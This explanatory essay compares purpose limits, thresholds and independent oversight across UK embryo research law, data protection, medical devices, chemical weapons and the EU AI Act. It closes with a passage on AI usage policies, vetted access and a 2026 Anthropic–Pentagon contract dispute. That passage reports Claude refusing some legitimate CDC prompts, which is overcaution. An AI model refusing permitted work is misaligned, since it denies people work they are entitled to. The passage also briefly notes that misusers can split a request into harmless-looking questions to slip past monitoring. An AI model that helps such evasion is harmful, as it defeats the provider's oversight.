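# Purpose Constraints, Measurable Safety Thresholds and Independent Oversight in AI Governance

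## The three elements, and one regime that has them all

AI governance consists of the laws, company policies and institutional practices that people use to try to control how others build and use artificial intelligence. The field is young, and most of its tools are borrowed from older fields. Governments have long allowed activities that frighten or divide the public, such as nuclear power and experiments on human embryos, under certain conditions.

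Three kinds of condition recur. A *purpose constraint* permits or forbids an activity according to the end it serves. A *threshold* is a value fixed in advance that, when crossed, triggers a duty, a review or a prohibition. *Independent oversight* is the checking of compliance by a body that the overseen party cannot appoint, silence, or deprive of money or information.

A *regime*, meaning the rules, bodies and procedures that govern one technology or activity, can have any of these elements without the others, but usually with some drawback. A purpose constraint that nobody checks amounts to a promise. A threshold without a purpose constraint permits anything that stays under the limit, however pointless or objectionable. An overseer without a threshold has only its own judgement, which the party it oversees can dispute every time. Grouping the three elements is just a convenient way to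 analyse regimes, and no law or school of thought puts them under one name.

### Some basic terms

Engineers and regulators use *risk* to mean the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, most simply by multiplying the two. An accident with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing one person comes to 0.001 expected deaths a year, and so does one with a one-in-a-million chance of killing a thousand. Many people would still think the second worse, and a regime can set its limits to reflect that. Nuclear and aviation regulators write some of their limits as numbers of this sort. A *risk threshold* is a limit stated in likelihood and severity. It is hard to apply to AI because nobody can yet reliably estimate the likelihood of the worst harms, so most AI thresholds use a stand-in. A *compute threshold* is set by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model,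 and a *capability threshold* by something the model can do, such as giving real help to a novice who wants to build a weapon.

A *general-purpose AI model* can do many tasks, such as drafting a contract, writing software and answering a question about chemistry, and companies can build it into many products. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable of these models. *Evaluations* are structured tests that researchers run to learn what a model can do, or what it tends to do when nobody steers it. Several frontier developers publish a *safety framework*, a document in which the company sets thresholds for its own models and commits to particular safeguards once a model reaches them.

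Evaluators, auditors and regulators have different roles and powers, though people often use the terms loosely. An *evaluator* is an outside organisation that tests models or reviews a developer's risk assessments. It might spend two weeks testing whether a model will help with a dangerous pathogen, then report the results. An *auditor* checks a developer against a stated standard and gives an opinion, for example on whether the company applied the safeguards it promised in its safety framework. A *regulator* is a public body with legal power to demand information, forbid activities and punish violations. Evaluators and auditors may have no power to stop a developer, however good their work is.

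### The Warnock committee and the 1990 Act

British law on human embryo research has all three elements in a simple form. The law grew out of the arrival of in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. The first IVF baby was born in 1978. In 1982 the government set up a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock, and its 1984 report, known as the Warnock Report, became the basis of the law.

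The committee asked how it is right to treat the embryo, and declined to rule on when human life or personhood begins. It concluded that the embryo deserves some protection in law but not absolute protection, according to *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body that studies ethical questions in biology and medicine. This was a compromise between people who wanted no embryo research and people who saw the early embryo as a cluster of cells like any other. It allowed research for good reasons, under supervision, up to a set point in the embryo's development.

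Parliament turned the compromise into the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*. Nobody may create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence, apart from some later exceptions for fertility treatment. The Act also created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which grants the licences.

The purpose constraint is a list of permitted purposes. The 1990 Act originally let the HFEA license an activity only if it appeared "necessary or desirable" for one of five purposes. Ministers could add others by regulation, but only for research that would increase or apply knowledge about disease or about how embryos form and develop, and only if both Houses of Parliament approved a draft. They did so once, through *The Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Research Purposes) Regulations 2001*, which made it possible to license research on stem cell therapies.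 According to its official notes, the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* amended the 1990 Act to merge the old and new purposes, and the list now in force has eight.

| Research purpose | In the 1990 list | In the list now |
|---|---|---|
| Better treatment of infertility | Yes | Yes |
| Causes of congenital disease | Yes | Yes, with other congenital conditions |
| Causes of miscarriage | Yes | Yes |
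| Better contraception | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting genetic abnormalities before implantation | Yes | Yes, now including mitochondria |
| Knowledge about serious disease | No | Yes |
| Treatments for serious disease | No | Yes |
| Knowledge about how embryos develop | No | Yes |

The last line of the table is broad, since almost any competent experiment on an embryo will increase knowledge about how embryos develop. The list by itself therefore no longer excludes much serious science, though it still excludes frivolous and purely commercial uses. A second test in the 1990 Act is stricter. The HFEA had to be satisfied that the research needed embryos, so a team that could get its answer from mice would fail even if its purpose was on the list.

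The Act sets the threshold at the appearance of the primitive streak, after which no licence can authorise anyone to keep or use an embryo. The streak is a groove that forms at about two weeks and marks the start of gastrulation, when a single layer of cells begins to reorganise into the three layers that give rise to the organs. The Act treats the streak as having appeared by the end of 14 days at the latest, not counting any time the embryo is frozen. The 1990 version counted from the day the egg and sperm were mixed. The version now in force, under the heading *Activities governed by the Act*, counts from the day the process of creating the embryo began, which also covers embryos made in other ways.

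The HFEA provided the oversight, and the 1990 Act restricted who could sit on it. No doctor, embryo researcher or funder of embryo research could be its chair or deputy chair. People from those groups had to make up at least a third of the other members but fewer than half, so the HFEA had expert members who could not outvote the rest. It was less independent of the government than of researchers, because the health minister appointed all the members and the government provided part of the money.

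### One project, from application to inspection

Suppose a university team wants to find out why some embryos fail soon after they implant in the womb, a possible cause of repeated miscarriage. The steps it would follow are those of the 1990 Act as originally passed, with current practice where the Nuffield Council describes it. Later amendments have changed some details.

The team applies on the HFEA's form and pays a fee. It names a "person responsible", who will supervise the work and answer for it, and identifies the premises. It must also describe the project, because a research licence covers a specified project and not a laboratory's work in general. According to the Nuffield Council's companion briefing on the science (2025), applicants must show a specific purpose, clear experimental endpoints, and records that an outsider can audit to confirm that no embryo went past the limit.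 The team's purpose qualifies because "causes of miscarriage" is on the list. It will be harder to show that the project cannot be done without human embryos.

The HFEA's licence committee receives a report on an inspection of the premises before it considers the application, unless an inspector has visited within the past year. The committee must satisfy itself that the premises are suitable, and about the character, qualifications and experience of the person responsible. At least one committee member must have no involvement in any licensed activity. If the committee intends to refuse the application, it gives its reasons and the team has 28 days to ask for a hearing. After a refusal, the team can appeal to the HFEA itself, and then to the courts on a point of law. Nobody who took part in the first decision may sit on the HFEA appeal. The applicant must acknowledge the licence conditions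 in writing before the committee grants the licence, which lasts at most three years.

The team also needs embryos, most of which come from IVF patients who have some left over. These patients must consent to the use of their embryos in a specific, named project, so the purpose constraint comes from the donors as well as from the HFEA. In practice the team has to work with a fertility clinic, and only 12 clinics, about a tenth of the total, actively recruit donors. To create embryos for the experiment, the team would need a separate licence and would have to show an exceptional need that leftover embryos could not meet. Researchers rarely do this. The Council's review of British research found three published studies that used embryos made for the purpose and 121 that used donated ones.

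Once work starts, HFEA staff can enter at any reasonable time, read the records, examine the equipment and watch what people are doing. They can take away anything they may need as evidence. The 1990 Act required an inspection once every calendar year unless the committee thought one unnecessary. The team may use the embryos only for research projects, may not transfer them to a woman, and must destroy them when the licensed experiment ends.

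The committee can suspend a licence immediately, for up to three months at a time, on reasonable suspicion that something has gone wrong. It can also revoke a licence on several grounds, including misleading information in the application. The 1990 Act made working without a licence a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Parliament set a higher maximum of ten years for doing something that no licence can authorise, such as keeping an embryo past the limit, and that maximum still stands.

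### Why fourteen

Two considerations led the committee towards the second week. The first was sentience, because an embryo at that stage has no nervous system and so cannot feel pain. The second was individuation, the emergence of one definite individual, because an embryo can split into twins until about the time the primitive streak forms. Neither consideration gives an exact day. The Nuffield Council notes that the committee was clear that nothing happens on day 14 to give moral status to an embryo that lacked it.

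Warnock freely admitted that the number was arbitrary, according to *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, an article on the bioethics news site BioEdge. She defended it on practical grounds, saying that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records." She also insisted that the committee had not simply drawn the number out of a hat. She was right on both points. The committee had reasons to set the limit near 14 days, which would have ruled out day 60, but those reasons did not favour 14 over 13 or 15. It had to pick one, and it picked a number that inspectors could enforce.

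Had Parliament told researchers to stop when the embryo began to matter morally, every inspection could have led to a moral debate. Even the primitive streak, a physical feature, has to be identified under a microscope, usually by someone who would like to continue the work. The 14-day clause makes this biological limit enforceable by replacing that person's judgment with a date. A researcher whose embryo is developing slowly cannot argue that the streak has not appeared, because after 14 days the law treats it as having appeared. But if the streak appears earlier, on day 13 for example, the work must stop then.

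The number was also easy to accept because in 1990 nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than five or six days. The limit was more than a week beyond that, so it didn't prevent any research that was possible at the time.

### When the science caught up

For about a quarter of a century there was, as the Nuffield Council put it in 2017, no scientific prospect of sustaining an embryo past the limit. In 2016 two teams, at Cambridge and at Rockefeller University in New York, reported culturing embryos for almost that long. The Council's scientific briefing gives 12 to 13 days, and its ethical briefing gives 14. Either way, the rule had become a real constraint or was about to. The good record of compliance before 2016 is therefore weak evidence of how the rule holds up under pressure, because it had not yet faced any.

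It isn't clear how much the 14-day rule limits research even now. In June 2026 the Nuffield Council wrote that researchers now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, not because they are technically unable to culture them longer. Yet its scientific briefing found no study that had taken a human embryo past day 14, even in the few places where the law might allow it. The 2016 cultures also lacked maternal tissue and did not fully reproduce normal development. Other groups have cultured monkey embryos to about 27 days, which suggests that longer human cultures are feasible, though not necessarily easy.

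In late 2024 the HFEA's chief executive, Peter Thompson, announced that the Authority favoured extending the limit on embryo research to 28 days. He was giving a speech, *The Embryo and the Regulator*, to a conference on the Warnock Report's fortieth anniversary. The Authority's main reason was that the third and fourth weeks of development are a "black box". They are very hard to study because researchers get hardly any tissue from miscarriages or terminations before about day 28, yet some miscarriages and congenital diseases may start in those weeks. The Authority also argued that, since embryo research is lawful, it is ethical to learn as much as possible from each embryo. It cited evidence that most of the public would accept an extension under tight regulation.

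Opponents of all embryo research reject this. People who accept the current rules have a narrower objection, that work on the second week has barely begun and nobody knows how closely conditions in a culture dish would match the womb in the fourth week. The HFEA answered that researchers don't need to finish studying one period before starting on the next, because they would learn different things from the later weeks. That seems right, but it doesn't address the doubt about how well a dish would match the womb, which only experiments could settle.

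The proposal would also shift much of the control from the fixed threshold to the overseer. A team that wanted to go past day 14 would have to persuade a licence committee that it needed a particular number of extra days, and the general principle would be to stop as early as the research allowed. The outer limit would still be a fixed number of days, but the committee would set the working limit for most projects. Thompson confirmed to the audience that Parliament would also have to remove or rewrite the reference to the primitive streak (BioNews, 2024). Moving a limit soon after people reach it sets an awkward precedent. Defenders of the change can fairly reply that Warnock's committee never claimed day 14 was sacred, and that Parliament, not the laboratories, would be moving the limit.

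Parliament has not changed the 14-day rule. The House of Lords debated fertility law on 4 June 2026 on a motion from Baroness Deech, a former chair of the HFEA. Mondaq's *House Of Lords Debate On Fertility Treatment Regulation* reports complaints that the regime cannot keep pace with innovation and that inspection is uneven. The Nuffield Council has been reviewing the rule, with a citizens' summit of more than 100 people, and planned to publish its final report in autumn 2026. On its *Public dialogue* pages, updated on 3 December 2026, the Council was still asking visitors whether it was time to revisit the rule.

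On 10 November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos purely for research, Infobae reports in *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026). Previously, the law allowed them to use only embryos left over from IVF. The new law changes where embryos may come from but keeps the 14-day limit, although the Health Council of the Netherlands had favoured 28 days in 2023.

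### What made the case easy

Embryo research is unusually easy to regulate, partly because there is so little of it. The Nuffield Council counted 18 licensed projects in the United Kingdom in late 2025, each tied to known premises and a named supervisor, so a small inspectorate can visit them all. Donated embryos are also scarce. Their number fell from a peak of around 17,000 in 2004 to 675 in 2019, and a busy laboratory might use 300 in a year. Frontier AI developers are few too, but their models reach millions of users, and once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy.

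An embryo is also visible. An inspector can compare the dish with the logbook and see the feature that matters under a microscope. A dangerous capability in an AI model has no such mark, so developers have to look for it with evaluations, and a poor evaluation can miss it. Embryo research now faces a similar difficulty. Scientists can grow *stem cell-based embryo models*, structures made without egg or sperm that imitate parts of an embryo, and some of these resemble parts of an embryo at 18 to 21 days. They fall outside the Act, so the 14-day limit does not apply, and for now a voluntary code covers them. The Nuffield Council wants Parliament to set separate red lines for them and warns against simply classifying them as embryos, an approach that has nearly halted the research in Australia.

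Every embryo takes the same two weeks to reach the limit, so a researcher knows on the first day which day will be the last. Lawmakers also had time. The Act came eight years after Warnock's committee was set up, and another 26 years passed before anyone came near the threshold. In the ten years since then, Parliament has been able to leave the matter open without the science getting far ahead of it. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, release new models every few months, and they often don't know what a model can do until they have trained it.

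## How a purpose constraint is written and enforced in law

The HFEA can hold researchers to a list of purposes because it reads every application before work begins. Most activities are too common for a regulator to review each one in advance, so a law that constrains their purpose usually leaves the first judgement to the company or government doing the work and gives inspectors some way to check it later.

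A law that enforces a purpose constraint has to provide for four steps. A party declares its purpose before it starts, and somebody then compares each use with the declaration. Because people can misstate their purpose, inspectors also need observable facts from which to infer the real one. If the purpose changes, the party has to get new permission. European data protection law is most detailed on comparing uses, American medical device law on handling changes of purpose, and the Chemical Weapons Convention on inferring purpose. The EU's AI Act has some version of each step.

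### Comparing uses: personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has been the EU's main privacy law since 2018. Under Article 5(1)(b), an organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later process the data in a way incompatible with those purposes. Lawyers call this *purpose limitation*. A vague purpose doesn't count as specified. In a 2013 opinion on the same wording in an older law, EU data protection regulators wrote that "improving users' experience" and "future research" would usually be too vague without more detail.

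Reusing data for a new purpose can be lawful if that purpose is compatible with the old one. If the organisation has neither people's consent to the new purpose nor a specific law that allows it, it must judge compatibility by weighing the five factors in Article 6(4). For example, a company records what people say to its voice-operated speaker so that the speaker can carry out their commands. The company now wants to use the recordings to train a model that predicts illness from the sound of a voice. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021) mentions this kind of reuse as one with real benefits. The table compares the illness model with a more modest plan to train the speaker to mishear fewer commands.

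| Factor in Article 6(4) | Predicting illness | Mishearing fewer commands |
|---|---|---|
| Link between old and new purpose | Weak | Close |
| Context in which people gave the data | They wanted music or a timer | They wanted the speaker to understand them |
| Nature of the data | Reveals health, which has special protection | Ordinary speech, some of it private |
| Possible consequences | A wrong or leaked diagnosis | Few, unless staff listen in |
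| Safeguards, such as encryption | Helpful, but a voice can identify its owner | The same |

The illness model would probably fail the test, and the company would have to ask its customers for consent. The speech model would probably pass. Neither result is certain, because Article 6(4) sets no weights for the factors and no passing score, and the company itself makes the first assessment.

Article 5(1)(b) also treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose, provided that the organisation has suitable safeguards. The GDPR's preamble gives "research" a broad meaning that includes privately funded work. If the company could credibly call its illness model a research project, it would avoid the compatibility test, but it would still have to satisfy the separate rules on health data.

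Some critics want to drop purpose limitation altogether. Biega, a computer scientist, and Finck, a law professor, quote Axel Voss and Yann Padova, who argued in 2015 that innovation needs data processing "without a pre-determined purpose", and Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins, who expected that Europe would have to abandon the principle. Biega and Finck reply that many systems could work with much less data than they use, since each extra batch improves them less than the one before. This is a good answer to the claim that companies need ever more data, but a weaker one to Voss and Padova, who argued that nobody can foresee every good use of data when collecting it. A better reply to them is that the GDPR allows unforeseen uses if the organisation justifies them or asks people for consent.

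### Managing change: medical devices

In medical device law, the declared purpose determines how much the maker has to prove. Suppose a company has software that finds suspicious spots on chest scans. If it sells the software as an aid to radiologists, it has to show that radiologists read scans well with the software's help. Selling the same software to clear healthy patients with no radiologist involved takes much stronger evidence, because the company has to show that the software alone rarely misses a cancer.

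The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not have to accept the purpose stated on a product's label. Its rules define intended use by the "objective intent" of the people responsible for the label, and it can infer that intent from advertising, the product's design or the way the company distributes it. Since 2021, however, the rules have stated that a company's knowledge that doctors use its approved device in some other way is not enough, on its own, to prove that the company intends that use.

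Software also changes more often than most devices. Ordinarily a maker must file a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which is a heavy burden for a company that retrains its model every few months. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. According to FDA guidance, the plan should describe the intended modifications, set out how the maker will develop and test each one, and assess their benefits and risks. The maker can then carry out those changes without a new submission.

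For example, a company whose software flags bleeding on head scans might plan to retrain it on images from new brands of scanner. The plan would specify in advance the test images and the minimum share of bleeds that the retrained version must catch. The company would not release a version that fell below that minimum. If the company also wants the software to flag tumours, the plan doesn't cover the change, because the intended use is different and the FDA has to review the evidence again.

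This arrangement suits products with a single task. By early 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices, 76% of them in radiology, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), a comparison of six ways of governing AI. Most were narrow systems whose performance the FDA's reviewers could still assess, and none used generative AI. The maker of such a device can list likely changes to it and test them against its one declared task.

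### Inferring purpose: chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons to include all toxic chemicals and their precursors, except where they are intended for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this rule, set out in Article II, the *general purpose criterion*. The treaty could not simply ban a list of chemicals, because many have ordinary industrial uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ballpoint ink but can be converted into mustard gas in one step. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not rely on toxicity; and law enforcement.

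The words about types and quantities let inspectors check a government's stated purpose against what it holds. If a government says its 50 tonnes of thiodiglycol are for making ink, inspectors can compare that amount with what an ink factory of that size uses, and the government has to explain any surplus. Governments must declare plants that handle more than a tonne of thiodiglycol in a year, and international inspectors can visit the larger ones. For nerve agents and other chemicals with hardly any peaceful use, the treaty caps each country's total at one tonne.

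The criterion also covers unlisted chemicals. The treaty's schedules of named chemicals only determine what governments must declare and what inspectors may routinely visit. No schedule named the Novichok nerve agent that attackers used in Salisbury, England, in 2018, and member states did not agree to add such agents until 2019. The agent was still a chemical weapon, because murder is not a permitted purpose. The case also shows a weakness in the quantity test, since the poison fitted inside a perfume bottle and a laboratory might hold that much for research on antidotes.

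### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts AI systems largely by what people will use them for. Its central term is *intended purpose*, a notion from EU product safety law, as CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* explains. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines it as the use that the *provider* intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The provider develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses the system.

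Regulators therefore determine a system's purpose from documents, but *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024) notes that a provider's stated objectives can be narrower than the system's capabilities and can differ from the deployer's purposes. A company could try to exploit this by ruling out risky uses in its terms of service while advertising the product for every use.

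The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, would block that tactic. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the system's intended purpose. An exclusion in the terms of service has no effect if the company's own examples and marketing promote the excluded use. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

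### Prohibited practices

Article 5 of the Act bans some practices, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to *Chapter II*, an online guide to the prohibitions. The original list had eight entries, including social scoring, scraping facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases, and predicting that someone will commit a crime from their profile or personality alone. Some entries depend explicitly on purpose. For example, an employer may not use AI to infer its workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons.

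A company can break the ban on harmful manipulation without intending to distort anyone's behaviour. Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) explains in *Prohibited practices* that the ban applies to systems with either "the objective or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, if the other conditions are also met.

In July 2026 the EU added bans on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on those that make child sexual abuse material. Under the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider breaks the law if the system's intended purpose is to make such material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making the material. The preamble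 to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives refusal training and content filters as examples of safeguards, and it exempts deployers who generate such material by accident.

This division is sensible. It is fair to hold a provider responsible for what its system produces, whatever the provider intended, because the provider can test the system. A user who typed an innocent request and got an illegal picture had no chance to test it first.

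The Convention forbids any use of a toxic chemical outside the permitted purposes, whereas the Act permits any practice that Article 5 does not name. Legislators therefore have to add each new abuse to the Act's list after it appears. When the Commission consulted member states in May and June 2025, most of those present saw no need to change the list, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Just over a year later, the EU added the two bans, citing the widespread use of AI to make this material.

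### High-risk uses and changes of purpose

Most of the Act's duties apply to *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates and that needs an outside assessment, or because its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* lists these areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task, but never those that profile people.

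The provider classifies its own system, and national authorities supervise. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the draft guidelines rule out two easy ways around the classification. Putting a human in the loop does not change a system's purpose, so it does not change the classification. A company also cannot split one hiring tool into several harmless-looking parts, because regulators will judge linked systems and agents by their combined purpose.

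Under Article 25, a company can become the provider of a high-risk AI system by changing the purpose of an existing one, even if it develops no AI itself. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives the example of a recruitment firm that builds an agent to sift CVs on a general chatbot not classified as high-risk. The firm then has the same obligations as the original provider of a hiring tool. It must manage the risks, write the technical documentation, assess whether the system conforms to the Act and register it in an EU database.

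The chatbot's maker stops being the provider of that system. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, it must still help the firm with documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it has "clearly specified" that customers are not to turn its product into a high-risk system. Makers have a strong incentive to include that restriction, and a firm that ignores it takes on a provider's full duties without the help it needs to meet them. Guidelines on these duties were still in preparation in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

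The Act also has a counterpart to the FDA's change plan. A change counts as a *substantial modification*, which can trigger a new assessment, only if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment.

Much of this does not yet apply. The July 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 25, partly because the technical standards were late.

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
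|---|---|---|
| Original eight prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Bans on intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Even then, the rules will apply to most systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

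### Where purpose rules fail

A purpose can be so broad that it excludes very little, as the embryo research list now shows. The Chemical Weapons Convention also permits a broad purpose, "law enforcement", which it does not define. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Member states did not settle the question until 2021, when they voted that spraying such chemicals is inconsistent with law enforcement.

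The AI Act gives companies a reason to define a system's purpose narrowly, because under the Commission's draft guidelines a provider that claims a broad purpose takes on the duties of a high-risk system. The incentive under the GDPR is the opposite, since an organisation whose broad purpose goes unchallenged gains freedom to reuse data. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft guidelines as creating a presumption against broadly marketed systems, and warns that the presumption may be hard to rebut. This approach works well for a hiring tool but is awkward for a general-purpose model, which people buy for its breadth.

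The use of data can also expand gradually, with each step looking like a small extension of the last. The GDPR addresses this by requiring organisations to compare every new use with the purpose at the time of collection, however many uses came in between. But organisations make this comparison themselves, and they still hold data they may be tempted to reuse. A firmer approach is to make the data difficult to reuse. Article 4a, which the EU added to the AI Act in 2026, lets companies process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias in AI systems. They must put technical limits on its reuse, keep it from other parties, and delete it when they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first.

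A purpose constraint is hardest to enforce when the purpose leaves no trace. A chemist with a secret plan still has to buy precursors, but someone who misuses an AI system may leave only a few prompts, which the provider may not keep. Lawmakers have two main ways to address this. They can infer purpose from evidence that is hard to fake, such as stockpiles and advertising, or they can stop relying on intent and hold the provider responsible for what was foreseeable, as in the new image bans. The foreseeability approach is easier to enforce, but it regulates safeguards rather than purposes, so someone has to decide what safeguards are adequate.

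### How well people comply

Good figures on compliance with purpose limitation are hard to find, because most reuse happens inside databases that outsiders cannot see. In 2019 Belgium's data protection authority fined a mayor €2,000 for sending election messages to residents who had emailed about a planning matter. In 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million to settle a US government complaint over its use of phone numbers and email addresses to target advertising. More than 140 million users had supplied them for purposes such as account security. The Belgian residents saw the misuse in their inboxes and complained, whereas Twitter's users saw nothing unusual and the practice lasted about six years. Regulators probably hear about a larger share of the misuse that people can see.

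Biega and Finck conclude that regulators have not enforced data protection law enough, that concrete guidance is lacking, and that it is difficult to measure whether a system complies. They find that training makes matters worse because nobody has a practical way to remove personal data from a finished model without considerable cost. Ordering a company to retrain a large model is a much bigger step than ordering it to delete a misused mailing list, so a company that has already trained its model can expect the regulator to hesitate.

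The AI Act has hardly any enforcement record. Its first prohibitions have applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them have applied only since August 2026, and in May 2026 member states were still choosing the enforcement authorities. Companies preparing for the high-risk rules also have few standards to work from. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, shows that by October 2026 the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

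## Limiting the purposes of general-purpose AI

An inspector can check a hiring tool against the purpose its provider declared, but a general-purpose model has no such purpose. One customer uses it to write bedtime stories and another to look for flaws in banking software, and the developer may have had neither in mind. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this problem by applying its intended-purpose test to each system built on the model. Some scholars think most regulation of general-purpose AI should work that way.

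### Models or applications

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that rules should apply to applications and their effects, because the model itself is a poor target. Older AI systems had a common function, which was to help someone make a decision about a person, such as a job applicant, borrower or tenant. These systems raised the same concerns about fairness and accountability, so lawmakers could write one set of rules for all of them.

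General-purpose models also do that kind of work, along with much else. A children's story may contain unsuitable content, a legal draft may invent facts or breach client confidentiality, and code may have security holes. A rule for the whole model cannot account for these differences, so lawmakers have to rely on technical properties such as model size and training compute, which are easy to measure but often poor proxies for harm. Wang and colleagues call the resulting rules broad in scope but shallow in substance.

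Wang and colleagues see the same problem in testing. Testers of a loan-scoring system know what it is meant to predict and which inputs it will receive, and they can compare its answers with real outcomes. With a general-purpose model, they have to choose the tasks, which often don't resemble what people do with the model. Wang and colleagues therefore want regulators to use technical proxies sparingly and to consider the whole chain of events that leads to a harm. In a case of AI-written fraud, for example, that chain would include the bank that moves the money.

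This is convincing for hiring, lending or legal advice, where a regulator or professional body already knows the field, but less so where there is no application to regulate. A person who asks a chatbot for help making a pathogen has not built a product, and there is no company between that person and the developer. Penalties for misuse also come too late if the harm is irreversible. A model can also cause trouble while its developer is still testing it, before any customer has a purpose for it.

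The disagreement is about how much a harm depends on its setting. Whether a model's score for a job applicant is unfair depends on the job, the applicant and what the employer does with the score, so the rule should cover how the model is used. Working instructions for a biological weapon are dangerous in nearly any setting, so it makes sense to regulate the model itself. *Dual-use* capabilities, which serve good and bad purposes equally well, are harder cases. Finding security flaws is one example, since defenders and attackers need the same skill.

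### Usage policies and vetted access

The easiest way to limit a model's purposes is a *usage policy*, a list of things customers agree not to do. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic combines such a policy with two other safeguards in the commercial version of its model, Claude. Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions. It also runs software that detects activity the company considers harmful and can sometimes intervene.

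A usage policy alone restrains only honest customers, so the provider also needs some way to see how people use the system. Even then, a prompt is weak evidence of purpose. A security engineer and a thief can ask the same question about the same flaw, and a thief can split a project into questions that each look harmless.

A provider that guesses cautiously will turn away people with good reasons to ask. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. The CDC could get this fixed because Anthropic knew who it was, but a graduate student with the same question might have given up.

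With *customer verification*, the provider checks who the customer is, rather than inferring a purpose from the words of a prompt, and allows a known laboratory or security firm to do more than other customers. This requires reliable proof of identity, and it fails when someone steals an account or resells access, or when an employee of the laboratory uses its access for their own purposes.

For the most sensitive capabilities, a provider can restrict the whole model to vetted users. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which uses its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic briefed senior officials before giving anyone outside the company access to the model, and later gave access to government partners. The arrangement resembles an embryo research licence, except that the company, not a public body, chooses the users and sets the terms. Vetted access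 also protects the public only until another developer offers a similar capability to everyone.

Vetting customers does not always lead to closer supervision. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, records a risk score for each prompt, but the software cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores, so it has to rely on its contracts with these customers.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

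A dispute in 2026 showed how far a contract can limit a government's use of AI. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been using Anthropic's Claude Gov since March 2025. The usage policy that applied to the department was looser than the commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or see how the department used the model.

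In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all the restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a *supply chain risk*, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic endangers national security and the second that national security depends on it.

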